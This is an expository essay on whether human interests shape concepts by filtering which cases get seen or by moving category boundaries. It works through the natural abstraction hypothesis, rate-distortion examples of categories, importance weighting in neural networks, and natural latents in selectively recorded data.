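# Do human interests filter the data or draw the boundaries? Two readings of human-shaped concepts

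## Two claims about how human interests shape concepts

People who have always lived on an island near the equator and have never encountered snow usually have no concept of it. This is because they lack the experience, and their aims and values have little to do with it. After a winter in the mountains, they would tell snow from hail and sand much as anyone else does.

Suppose a people know snow and sand equally well and cross both on foot with heavy loads. They care whether the ground will bear a walker. They have one concept that covers powder snow and loose dune sand, another that covers wind-packed snow and wet sand, and none that covers all snow but no sand. Further experience would not change this, because they have already seen everything their neighbours have seen. Their concepts differ from their neighbours' because they use the ground differently.

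Hardly anyone disputes that human concepts, and the texts people write, reflect what people care about. The two cases of the imaginary walkers illustrate two explanations for this. *Salience filtering* is the claim that human interests change how often people observe or mention things, but not which concepts describe them. *Goal-relativity* is the claim that interests determine where a concept's boundary falls, so that different goals give different concepts for the same data. Which claim is right, and for which concepts, helps determine whether a mind with quite different interests would form concepts that people could recognise.

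### What a concept is

One can describe a concept as a division of cases. The concept "snow" covers some things and leaves out others, and its boundary is the division between them. Goal-relativity is the claim that this boundary falls in different places for people with different aims.

One can also describe a concept as a hidden variable, something nobody observes directly but which summarises what the observable features of a case have to do with one another. Someone who glimpses a tail fin and scales may conclude that the animal is a fish, and from that expect gills. Once it is settled that the animal is a fish, the fin tells the observer little more about the gills. In symbols, if x₁, …, xₙ are the features and Λ is the hidden variable, then

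P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ),

which says that the features are independent of one another once Λ is known. Real features satisfy this only roughly. In these terms goal-relativity says that people with different aims summarise the same features by different variables, while salience filtering says that they use the same variables and have more practice with some than with others.

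A word is a public label. One label can stand for several concepts, and many concepts have no label. Counting a language's words for snow therefore measures its vocabulary and gives only indirect evidence about what its speakers can tell apart.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of the recent interest in the question comes from a conjecture about minds in general. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) set out a programme for checking it. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), posted the essay on the forum LessWrong on 6 April 2021. The conjecture has two parts, and his wording is preserved in the forum's reference entry *Natural Abstraction*. The first is that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that for most systems, the information that matters far away has many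 fewer dimensions than the system itself, and these short summaries are exactly the high-level concepts that people typically use. The second is that the summaries are "natural", in that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn to use approximately the same" high-level concepts.

"Far away" can mean distant in space or time, or many causal steps removed. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's work, Erik, Leon and Lawrence explain the idea with a mouse fleeing a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat has effects, but noise washes them out before they could make any difference that the mouse could predict. The cat's position and direction have lasting effects, so tracking them helps the mouse and would help many other creatures with other concerns.

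Wentworth also stated the hypothesis more loosely in a May 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He said that many kinds of agents under selection pressure would converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that people use these "for the most part". This version allows exceptions, so refuting it would take a large share of human concepts with eccentric boundaries, not just one.

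Salience filtering fits the hypothesis well. Erik and colleagues break the hypothesis into smaller claims, including that most cognitive systems learn subsets of the same abstractions. For example, one system may track a rotating gear's speed and another its mass or temperature, but none will track the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it. A mind's interests could determine which subset it learns without changing the set of abstractions it draws from. Goal-relativity is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis because, as Erik and colleagues accept, which abstractions are useful depends on what one needs to predict. They reply that most cognitive systems need to predict similar things, for the reason that the cat's hairs illustrate. This reply assumes that the goals of different minds overlap enough, which could be true for gears but not for other subjects. Philosophers have long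 debated a related question about natural kinds, which are categories that reflect real structure in the world and not human convention.

Developers train language models largely by having them predict the next word in a corpus, a large collection of writing, and adjusting their parameters to make the actual next word more probable. If human interests act only through salience filtering, a corpus resembles a sample of the world with too much of some things and too little of others. If goal-relativity is also true, the writers have already sorted the world by their own purposes, and a model has to learn their sorting to predict their words well. A commenter on Wentworth's essay similarly argued that training a system to predict the English captions of pictures strongly encourages it to sort the pictures into English categories. Agreement between people and a model that learned from their writing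 is therefore weak evidence that the world alone would have led both to the same concepts.

### Changing the data and changing the goals

The two claims can be tested separately, because an experimenter can change either the data or the learner's goals while holding the other fixed. The data are the cases the learner has to handle and how often each occurs. The goals are what the learner uses its concepts for, and they determine which confusions matter.

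| | The data change, the goals stay the same | The goals change, the data stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Salience filtering | Learners gain or lose concepts, or grow surer of them; the boundaries of the concepts they keep do not move | Concepts stay as they were |
| Goal-relativity | More shared data does not bring learners with different goals into agreement | Boundaries move, and cases that belonged together come apart |

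The upper left cell is the most open to challenge of the four. A learner with room for only a few categories may shift their boundaries towards whatever is common, even if its goals stay the same. Frequency would then explain some of what the table attributes only to interests.

"Data" is also better defined as only the cases that a learner attends to and has to deal with. In the discussion below *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth imagines an alien that observes the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface. It will probably have no concept of trees, just like an alien that has never observed the Earth. "Indifference has a similar effect to lack of data," he writes. The indifferent alien's instruments might have received the same light as those of an observer that does have the concept, so a careless test would conclude that a change of goals had altered the concept.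 Under the narrower definition, the alien's indifference is a case of salience filtering. This definition requires a stricter experiment, because two groups shown the same pictures do not have the same data if one group ignores half of them.

Attention to *properties*, by contrast, falls under goal-relativity because it changes the boundary itself. The walkers in the example attend to every patch of snow and sand, as their neighbours do, but they give weight to firmness and hardly any to temperature or colour, which changes which patches count as alike. The blog post *What's a good ontology?* (2015) makes the same point about image recognition, where a program has to group pictures by some measure of similarity. According to the post, the best measure is subjective until people agree on a goal, such as labelling a shared set of images correctly. The post also argues that some concepts divide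 reality better than others. Its example of a bad one is "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise, which no real speaker would find a use for. The two views are compatible, because the world may rule out a great many boundaries and still leave several for interests to decide between.

Outside the laboratory, data and goals tend to change together. Another participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay cites American land law, which traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, the law changed so that owners could not forbid flights overhead. The commenter thinks the concept of ownership had served one purpose, and people redrew it to serve a second once it got in the way of something else they valued. This seems to show goal-relativity,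 but the aeroplane was also a new kind of case that no earlier owner had needed to think about. Wentworth rejects the example for a different reason. He argues that a legal definition is only a proxy for a concept, and that people revise the proxy when new situations show that they drew it badly. We can't tell from this case which reading is right, because nobody measured the concept separately from the law.

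### Concepts that plainly depend on goals

It is hard to deny that some concepts depend on human goals. *Value-laden*, a reference entry on the AI alignment site Alignment Forum, uses that term for any category that an agent could not reliably identify without a lot of complicated information about human goals. If a cure for cancer raised the level of thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, most people would not care. If it raised serotonin by 5 per cent and altered the patient's mood, most people would call that an important side effect. A system could predict both changes perfectly and still be unable to tell which is "important", because that depends on what patients care about. The entry similarly defines "poison" as roughly a substance that leads to an outcome people value little when someone gives it to a human, and notes that people could disagree about whether vodka qualifies.

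Its hardest example is "person". Programmers might train a system on ordinary cases, such as people and rocks, and never think to include a brain in cryonic suspension, frozen in the hope of later revival. By many physical measures, the frozen brain is more like a rock than a walking, talking human. Someone who wants to avoid harming thinking creatures would still presume it is a person until proven otherwise. Eliezer Yudkowsky presented an older version of this idea in an August 2008 essay. According to a summary passed on by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories*, he argued that people draw the boundary of "alive" largely according to what matters to them, and that this is why new medical technology creates new moral dilemmas.

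These examples show less than they might appear to, because "important" and "poison" are evaluative terms, or nearly so, and we would expect their boundaries to depend on values. *Value-laden* assumes that a system could arrive at "thyroid" and "serotonin" just by modelling human biology well. So the two claims need not compete as theories of every concept. Goal-relativity may be true of "poison" and false of "serotonin", and it remains open how many ordinary descriptive concepts, such as "snow" and "fish", behave like "poison".

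### Three effects of interest

Arguments about human-shaped concepts often run together three different effects.

Someone may lack a concept altogether, as in Wentworth's examples of the island without snow and the indifferent alien. A missing concept at first seems to favour salience filtering, since the islanders have no view about where snow ends and so don't disagree with the mountain people. We can check by giving the islanders experience of snow and seeing whether they draw the usual boundary.

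Some people may also divide a domain more finely than others. A skier who separates powder, crust and slush has three categories where a casual visitor has one, and merging the three recovers the visitor's concept of "snow" exactly. At first sight, this difference in granularity also favours salience filtering, because long exposure gives a learner both the evidence and the opportunity to draw extra distinctions, and no existing boundary has moved. Wentworth accepts that people may have many notions of snow where others have one, and he holds that each notion is still unambiguous. How much languages actually differ in their words for snow is a separate empirical question. The support for salience filtering is weaker here than in the case of the missing concept, because a skier who confuses powder with crust may fall, and so the consequences of mistakes could explain the finer categories just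 as well as exposure does.

The remaining effect is that one people draws a boundary that crosses another's. Two categories cross when they share some cases and each also covers a case that the other leaves out. "Snow" and the walkers' "soft ground" cross because both cover powder snow, but only "snow" covers wind-packed snow and only "soft ground" covers loose sand. Neither people can form the other's category by merging its own categories. This seems at first to favour goal-relativity, since more of the same experience would not turn one division into the other.

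Navigation offers a possible real case. The commenter who raised land law also describes, citing Hutchins (1995), how traditional Polynesian sailors track a voyage between two islands. They picture a third island, which is sometimes imaginary, and follow its position relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, which an imaginary island could not be. The traditional navigators, in turn, had extreme difficulty seeing what a bird's-eye chart represented. If one group had merely made finer distinctions than the other, it should have been able to merge them and understand the other. The case shows that experts can form different concepts of the same sea, but it does not show that their goals caused the difference, because the two groups differed in tools and training as well as purpose, and both wanted to reach the next island.

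Crossing boundaries can also be explained without goal-relativity. AXRP host Daniel Filan asked Wentworth about whales, which some biblical texts seem to count as fish and biologists class as mammals. Wentworth answered that words point to clusters of similar things, that these clusters have fuzzy edges, and that whales lie at the edge of two of them. "Fish" is the more useful concept for questions about a whale's body shape, and "mammal" for questions about its metabolism or genome. On this account, anyone can find both groupings in the animals, and a purpose only selects between them. Wentworth supports this view by claiming that the available abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A crossing boundary is clear evidence for goal-relativity only if the group that draws it cannot also find the other groups' boundary in the same data.

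## How frequency, the cost of errors and the number of categories set a boundary

Sorting many different things into a few categories loses detail. A traveller who hears only that there is "snow" ahead will prepare for typical snow and will sometimes be wrong about its depth or firmness. We can treat a set of categories as a lossy compression of the world and ask which set does the least damage. The answer depends on how often each thing turns up, how serious each mistake is and how many categories there are. Salience filtering and goal-relativity enter this calculation at different points, so we can work out when an observer could mistake one for the other.

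### Categories as lossy compression

Claude Shannon created rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression of this kind. The theory gives the smallest average error (the distortion) achievable when a description may use a given number of bits (the rate). As *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, every such problem has two inputs: the source distribution p(x), which is how often each item x turns up, and the distortion function d(x, z), a non-negative measure of the loss from using z in place of x.

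For categories, let c(x) stand for the prototype, or typical member, of the category that contains x. The best categories minimise the expected distortion

D = Σₓ p(x) d(x, c(x))

within some limit on capacity. The limit may be a number of categories, or it may be a number of bits. A limit in bits applies to the mutual information between item and category, meaning how much the category reveals about the item. When boundaries are sharp, this equals the average number of bits that a speaker needs to say which category an item falls into.

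Frequency and the cost of errors matter only when the number of categories is limited. A learner with a separate category for every item makes no errors, whatever p and d are, so people with different experiences and aims could all use the same scheme.

Salience filtering changes p, and goal-relativity changes d. The theory doesn't specify either. *Weak universality in sensory tradeoffs* (2016), which applies the theory to sense organs, says that the right choice of each depends heavily on the biological system. For colour words, *What we talk about when we talk about colors* (Twomey, Roberts and colleagues, 2021) takes p(x) to be how often speakers need to refer to colour x, and d to be the squared distance between two colours in a space where equal distances look about equally different.

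Squared distance is convenient because the best categories must then follow two rules, which are all we need for the examples below. First, each prototype is the average of its category's members, weighted by frequency. Second, each item belongs with the nearest prototype, so when items lie on a line, the boundary between neighbouring categories is halfway between their prototypes.

### Items spread along a line

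Suppose patches of ground lie evenly along a scale from 0, the softest, to 1, the firmest, and a learner can form only two categories. If the boundary is at b, the prototypes are the midpoints of the two parts of the scale, b/2 and (1 + b)/2. The boundary must lie halfway between them, so b = (1 + 2b)/4, which gives b = 0.5.

Now let frequency rise in proportion to firmness, so that p(x) = 2x. Firm patches are common and very soft ones are rare. The two averages become 2b/3 and (2/3)(1 + b + b²)/(1 + b), and placing b halfway between them gives

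b² + b − 1 = 0, so b = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

The prototypes are now at about 0.412 and 0.824. A patch at 0.55, which used to count as firm, now counts as soft. The boundary moved because the common patches account for most of the total error, and a narrower category at the firm end describes them more closely. Nobody's aims have changed, and an error of a given size is penalized as much as before.

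This confirms the doubt about the earlier table, which showed salience filtering as leaving the boundaries of existing concepts unchanged. Interests that only filter the data, by affecting how often people meet or record things, can still move a boundary if there are few categories and the items shade into one another. The strict claim that filtering leaves boundaries unchanged holds only if there is room for more categories or there are clear gaps between the items.

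### Two separate clusters

Suppose the items fall into two clusters with a gap between them, half spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.15 and half spread evenly from 0.85 to 0.95. The best two categories separate the clusters, with prototypes at 0.1 and 0.9 and the boundary at 0.5. If the lower cluster becomes nine times as common as the upper one, neither prototype moves, because each is an average within its own cluster. The boundary stays at 0.5 and no item changes category, so salience filtering is exactly right in this case.

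Keeping the clusters apart stops being the best choice when one of them becomes rare enough. It leaves an average squared error of 0.1²/12, or about 0.00083. The learner could instead split the common cluster in two and group the rare items with its upper half. This cuts the error within the common cluster by three quarters, or about 0.00062, but each rare item then adds an error of about 0.60, the square of its distance from the centre of that upper half. The split therefore gives a lower average error once the rare cluster's share is below 0.00062/0.60, or roughly one item in a thousand. The exact figure, which allows for a small shift in the best place to split, is about one in 960.

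Below that share, the best two-category scheme has no category for the rare cluster. Unlike the islanders who have never seen snow, a learner that has handled a million items may have seen several hundred members of the rare cluster, but it would still do better to use both categories for the common one.

A rare cluster can still keep its own category if errors about its members are harmful enough. If it makes up one item in 2,000 but those errors do ten times as much harm, it has about the same weight as a cluster of one in 200 and keeps its category. A forager, for example, can have good reason to keep a concept of a deadly mushroom that is rarely found.

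### A square with two features

Most things differ in more than one respect. Give each patch of ground a firmness and a temperature, both on a scale from 0 to 1, with every combination equally common. Let the cost of an error be

d = a × (error in firmness)² + b × (error in temperature)².

With only two categories, the learner can halve the range of one feature but must leave the other whole. The average squared error is 1/12 for a whole range and 1/48 for a halved one. Dividing by firmness leaves a total error of a/48 + b/12, and dividing by temperature leaves a/12 + b/48, so firmness is the better choice whenever a is greater than b. If a = 2 and b = 1, the totals are 0.125 and 0.1875. Sloping lines do no better. When both features matter equally, a diagonal cut leaves an error of 0.111, compared with 0.104 for a cut parallel to a side.

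Swapping a and b turns the best dividing line by 90 degrees. The walkers with heavy loads would divide the ground by firmness, while neighbours who store food in it would divide it by temperature. Knowing a patch's category for the walkers gives no information about its category for the neighbours.

How much goals change does not reliably predict how much categories change. With b at 1, raising a from 2 to 200 leaves the line where it is, but lowering a from 1.01 to 0.99 turns it completely. Two groups with almost the same concerns could therefore end up with categories that cut across each other, while two groups with very different concerns could share the same categories.

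### One boundary, several possible causes

Changing the relative cost of errors in two features is only one way for goals to alter d. Errors may also cost more for some items than for others, as with the deadly mushroom. If w(x) is the stakes attached to item x, the expected distortion on the line becomes

D = Σₓ p(x) w(x) (x − c(x))².

Frequency and the cost of errors appear only as a product, so if the number of categories is fixed, doubling an item's frequency relative to the others has the same effect on the best categories as doubling the cost of errors about it. The following results are for two categories on the line from 0 to 1.

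| How often items occur | What an error costs | Best boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often everywhere | The same everywhere | 0.5 |
| In proportion to x | The same everywhere | 0.618 |
| Equally often everywhere | In proportion to x | 0.618 |
| In proportion to x | In proportion to x | 0.691 |

An observer who finds a boundary at 0.618 cannot tell from its position whether firm ground is common or whether mistakes about it are serious.

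Machine learning researchers use this equivalence in practice. For decisions between two classes, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* proves a theorem on how to change the share of negative examples in a training set so that a learner that treats all errors as equally bad still makes the best decisions when they are not. Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom is 99 times as bad as throwing away a good one. A forager should then discard any mushroom with more than a 1 per cent chance of being poisonous. A program that discards only at 50 per cent will draw the same line if the ratio of poisonous to harmless examples in its training set is multiplied by 99. The paper also argues that such rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. So the equivalence holds for the best possible boundary, but a given learning method may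 respond differently to a change in how frequent the examples are than to a change in how bad the errors are.

The problem also arises outside categorization. *What is value* explains that, by the complete class theorem of decision theory, any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. (A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some.) The pair need not be unique, so someone's behaviour alone may fit several combinations of what they expect and what they want to avoid.

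Colour research faces the same ambiguity. Twomey and colleagues hold the measure of colour distance fixed and infer how often speakers need each colour, so if errors about a colour mattered more, their estimates would show this as greater need. The distance measure itself can also produce patterns that look like the effect of need. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, found that artificial vocabularies built from perceptual distance alone also distinguished warm colours more precisely than cool ones, a pattern that earlier researchers had attributed to need.

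### When capacity is measured in bits

The equivalence is only approximate if the limit is on bits and not on the number of categories. Misra, Goyal and Varshney (2008), in *Distributed Scalar Quantization for Computing*, worked out the difference for sensors that send rounded readings to a computer, which then calculates something from them. A rounded reading is a category on a line, and the stakes are high where a small error in the reading makes a large difference to the result. When there are many narrow categories, their analysis gives the best density of categories around x, relative to elsewhere on the line:

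- with a fixed number of categories, the density is proportional to the cube root of p(x)w(x);
- with a fixed number of bits, it is proportional to the square root of w(x).

The second formula does not include frequency. Suppose that one stretch of the line becomes eight times as common. With a fixed number of categories, they should be packed twice as densely there relative to elsewhere, but with a fixed number of bits, their relative density should not change. If errors there instead become eight times as costly, the relative density should double with a fixed number of categories and rise by a factor of about 2.8 with a fixed number of bits.

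The reason is that a speaker spends bits every time they use a category. A finer distinction among common items prevents errors on many occasions, but it also makes the description longer on those same occasions, and the two effects cancel. In symbols, the learner minimises

Σₓ p(x) [bits(x) + β w(x) (x − c(x))²],

where bits(x) is the length of the label for x's category and β sets how many bits it is worth spending to avoid a given error. The frequency p(x) multiplies both terms in the brackets, whereas the stakes w(x) multiply only the error. Higher stakes make a distinction more valuable without making it more expensive.

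Misra and colleagues give an example in which readings are spread evenly and the computer uses the square of each, so errors in high readings matter more. Compared with evenly spaced categories, categories adapted to this cut the average error by 35 per cent if their number is fixed and by 59 per cent if the average number of bits is fixed. At four bits, fixing the number of categories gives 16 and fixing the average number of bits gives 21, because an average of four bits can cover more than 16 categories when some are used more than others.

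A limit on bits also leaves much more room for rare things than a limit on the number of categories does. Suppose again that there are two clusters, and that the rare one accounts for one item in a thousand. If the limit is two categories, a category for the rare cluster uses as much capacity as a second category for the common one. Measured in bits, the rare cluster's category adds only about 0.011 bits per item on average, because speakers hardly ever use it, while splitting the common cluster adds about one bit. The two steps reduce the error by nearly the same amount, so a learner short of bits would keep the rare category first.

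Which limit applies to people is an empirical question, because learning a word takes effort and so does using it. Colour naming provides some evidence. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) compared two models on naming data from American English and 110 languages of non-industrialised societies. They measured a vocabulary's complexity in bits in one model and by its number of frequent terms in the other. On languages left out of the fitting, the first model's predictions differed from the real vocabularies by an average of 0.21, where zero is a perfect match, and the second model's by 0.47. Frequency and stakes are therefore probably not interchangeable for colour words. Frequency still matters in such small vocabularies because the cancellation in the analysis by Misra and colleagues becomes exact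 only as the number of categories grows very large.

### A filter that looks like a change of features

Stakes attached to single items are easy to confuse with frequency. The square shows that a change in which *features* matter can also be confused with frequency, even though it turns the boundary instead of sliding it.

Suppose that errors about temperature cost 20 per cent more than errors about firmness. If every combination is equally common, the best line divides the patches by temperature. Now suppose that people stay indoors in extreme weather, so they record only patches from the middle half of the temperature range. Temperature now varies half as much as firmness. The best line divides the feature with the larger product of error cost and squared range. This product is 1 for firmness and 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.3 for temperature, so the best line now divides the records by firmness. Dividing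 by temperature would be better only if errors about temperature cost more than four times as much as errors about firmness.

The filter has turned the boundary by 90 degrees without changing d. Both these people and a group that went out in all weathers would care more about temperature than about firmness. But someone who compared the two groups' categories would find that their boundaries crossed, and might wrongly conclude that the first group cared less about temperature.

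### Tests that separate the two claims

Since one set of categories can have several causes, telling the two claims apart requires changing something and watching what happens to the boundary.

The most direct method is to hold the data fixed and vary the goals. An experimenter shows two groups the same cases in the same proportions but penalises each group for different errors. If the groups draw different boundaries, the difference comes from d, because p is the same for both. Both groups should have to respond to every case so that neither can ignore part of the data.

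The reverse test is to hold the goals fixed and vary the data. This measures how far frequency alone can move a boundary, and so how large a shift can be explained without goals. If the items form well-separated clusters, the boundary should stay still through a ninefold change in frequency, but if they are evenly spread, a much milder change will move it. A study that used only one kind of material could therefore support either claim, depending on which kind it used.

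Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, switched people between pairs of frequencies and costs that call for exactly the same best behaviour. People who have only learned by trial and error which responses work best have no reason to change at the switch, whereas people who keep separate estimates of frequency and cost must revise both, and may make errors for a while if they revise one faster than the other. The results supported separate estimates in a task about timing intervals, but not in one where people had to correct for a rotation of their movements. The period of adjustment can therefore sometimes distinguish two causes that predict the same settled behaviour, but we can't assume that people represent frequency and cost separately in every task.

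When the only material is a record that people have already filtered, such as a collection of texts, weighting each recorded case by its true frequency divided by its recorded frequency restores the true frequencies. In the last row of the table above, items are recorded in proportion to x and errors are penalized in proportion to x, which puts the boundary at 0.691. If items really occur equally often at every x, restoring their frequencies moves the boundary back to 0.618. The remaining distance from 0.5 is due to the larger penalties for errors at higher x.

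Reweighting works only if someone knows the true frequencies and the record contains at least a few cases of every kind. It cannot restore patches that nobody recorded because of extreme weather. The rarest recorded cases also get very large weights, so the restored boundary may depend on a handful of observations. In a record where frequency rises as 2x, for example, a patch at 0.01 counts fifty times.

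The learner also has to respond to the weights, and neural networks often do not. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks on examples with unequal weights. The weights affected the networks' decisions early in training, but this effect faded as training continued if the network could separate the training examples by class. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a mathematical explanation for the fading.

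Later experiments in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) help to explain where the boundary ends up. When a straight line could separate the classes, simple models settled on the line with the widest margin on both sides, regardless of the weights. For the two clusters above, that line is at 0.5, halfway between the nearest items at 0.15 and 0.85. When no straight line could separate the classes, a linear model kept assigning more test cases to the class with the higher weights. So if a network's boundaries don't move after a correction for frequency, that is not evidence that goals drew them, because the network may simply have fitted every example.

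The remaining test is whether the difference disappears when capacity rises. In the case of the two clusters, a learner with a third category can split the common cluster and still keep the rare one separate, until the rare cluster's share falls to about one item in 5,000. On the square, the test compares people for whom errors about firmness matter twice as much as errors about temperature with people for whom the reverse is true. The two groups' boundaries cross when they have two categories, but with four categories and boundaries parallel to the sides, both groups do best by dividing the square into the same four quarters.

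Misra and colleagues define a "don't-care interval" as a range of values that occur in the data but whose differences don't affect the result. Such an interval gets a single category, however much capacity is available. Walkers who were completely indifferent to temperature would use every additional category for finer grades of firmness and would never draw the neighbours' line. A difference between the two groups that survives any increase in capacity therefore points to indifference or to cases missing from the data. If the difference disappears, either frequency or moderately unequal stakes could have caused it, and this test cannot determine which.

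Anyone who runs the test also needs to try several levels of capacity. In the colour model of Zaslavsky and colleagues that measures complexity in bits, the number of distinguishable categories changes in abrupt steps as the model puts more weight on accuracy, so a small increase in capacity may leave the categories almost unchanged when a slightly larger increase would add a category.

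## What a selective corpus does to the structure a learner can find

A learner with unlimited room for categories avoids most of these frequency effects, but it can still learn only from the record, and people choose what goes into the record. Their choices can change which features appear together as well as how often each one appears, and some of these changes harm a concept much more than others.

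### Natural latents

In the fish example, the observable features are independent of one another once the hidden variable is known. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call this condition *mediation* and add a second, *redundancy*, which requires that each part of the system alone determine the variable. For parts X₁, …, Xₙ and a variable Λ, redundancy means that for every j there is a function fⱼ such that Λ = fⱼ(Xⱼ).

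A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no information about the motion in the other.

When the conditions hold only approximately, we can measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error for part j is H(Λ | Xⱼ), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after we see that part. With two parts, the mediation error is the information each part still gives about the other once we know Λ.

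The paper's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who model the same observations with possibly different hidden variables. If Bob's variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. By redundancy, Alice can work out her variable from either part of the observations alone, so both parts contain that information, and all the information they share must pass through Bob's variable because it satisfies mediation. Alice's natural latent is therefore a function of any variable Bob uses to explain the connection between the parts.

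Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his hidden variable, because each trivially accounts for everything the parts have in common. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and does the same for another 1,000 tosses. The two results nearly always agree, and the redundancy error is about 0.058 bits. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the majority result to within twice that error, or about 0.12 bits.

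All this assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations, even if they disagree about other things. Wentworth and Lorell call this premise "Agreement on Observables". It usually fails for two learners that read differently selected records, and for a model that has read only what people wrote about the world and a person who has seen it.

### Filters that leave a latent in place

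Let s(x) be the probability that a case with features x enters the record. If P is the distribution in the world, the distribution in the record is

Q(x) = P(x) s(x) / Z, where Z = Σₓ P(x) s(x)

is the share of all cases that get in. For two parts with a natural latent Λ, this becomes

Q(x₁, x₂, λ) = P(λ) P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ) s(x₁, x₂) / Z.

Suppose first that the filter responds only to the latent, so that s(x₁, x₂) = g(λ). Engineers might log the state of a gas ten times as often when it is hot. The factor g(λ) is the same for every case with a given λ, so it cancels when we condition on λ:

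Q(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ), and Q(λ) = P(λ) g(λ) / Z.

The log exaggerates how often the gas is hot and distorts nothing else, so this is pure salience filtering. If Alice and Bob read logs with different filters of this kind, they disagree about the observations and the theorem's premise fails. But they don't need full agreement, because temperature is a natural latent in Bob's log too, and so whatever variable Bob uses to explain his log still determines temperature.

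Now suppose that the filter acts on each part separately, so that s(x₁, x₂) = s₁(x₁) s₂(x₂). Perhaps each chunk of gas has its own sensor, which tends to miss fast molecules, and the log includes only cases that both sensors caught. Then

Q(x₁, x₂ | λ) ∝ [P(x₁ | λ) s₁(x₁)] × [P(x₂ | λ) s₂(x₂)].

This is still a product of one factor for each part, so mediation still holds. Exact redundancy also holds, because a filter removes cases without altering them, and any reading that determined the temperature before filtering still determines it. But the log will contain too few fast molecules at every temperature, so a learner will find the right variable and be wrong about which speeds are typical at each temperature.

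These two kinds of filter can also act together without doing more damage. In general, mediation survives exactly when, for each value of λ, s is a product of factors, one for each part.

### Two coins

A filter that depends on the parts jointly can break this rule. If you toss two fair coins many times and record only the tosses with at least one head, the coins are independent across all the tosses but not in the record. The record contains three results (two heads, heads then tails, tails then heads), each with probability 1/3.

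Each coin now shows heads two times in three, which gives it an entropy of 0.918 bits. The entropy of the pair is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The mutual information between the coins is therefore

0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 ≈ 0.25 bits.

Someone who sees tails for the first coin in the record can be certain that the second landed heads, although neither coin influenced the other.

No natural latent accounts for this dependence exactly. A redundant variable would have to take the same value for "two heads" and "heads then tails", since the first coin is the same in both, and the same value for "two heads" and "tails then heads", since the second coin is. It would then be constant, and a constant explains none of the 0.25 bits. One learner could use the first coin as its hidden variable and another could use the second. Both would predict the record perfectly, but knowing one coin leaves an average of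 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the other, so neither learner could fully translate the other's variable into its own. Selection alone thus allows learners with identical records and predictions to explain the data differently.

A learner can sometimes detect this kind of filter. In *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024) imagine market data that include only the days on which two successive figures both passed a threshold. An analyst might conclude that the earlier figure drives the later one. The two figures alone can't show whether this is true, but another event can help. Suppose that this event, k, directly affects the later figure. Among cases where the later figure has the same value, the earlier figure and k will be dependent if the earlier figure also affects the later one, because the later figure is then a common effect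 of both. They will be independent if selection is the only link between the two figures. Zheng and colleagues prove that tests of this kind can identify selection in sequences if the sample is large and the causal structure doesn't contain certain patterns. They also applied the method to real music, in which a composer's theme determines which combinations of notes survive.

### Values and features that nobody reports

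If writers never mention cases where the latent has a particular value λ₀, then s = 0 for all those cases and Q(λ₀) = 0. A latent with only two values is then constant throughout the record. A constant can't explain any variation in the record, so a learner has no reason to form the concept, and reweighting the record can't recover it.

Omitting a whole *feature* from the corpus is less serious for a natural latent. The latent is redundant, meaning that every part determines it, so a learner that never sees one part can recover the latent from any of the others. If nobody ever wrote about gills, readers could still learn what a fish is from fins and scales. But if a distinction shows up in only one kind of remark, a learner can't recover it from a corpus that leaves those remarks out.

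### Small errors under heavy selection

If mediation holds exactly in the world and s is never greater than 1, the mediation error in the record is at most log₂(1/Z) bits, where Z is the share of cases the filter keeps. A filter that drops one case in a hundred can create no more than about 0.015 bits of new dependence. One that keeps only one case in a thousand could create nearly 10 bits, if the parts have enough detail to carry them. In the coin example, where the filter keeps three tosses in four, the limit is 0.415 bits.

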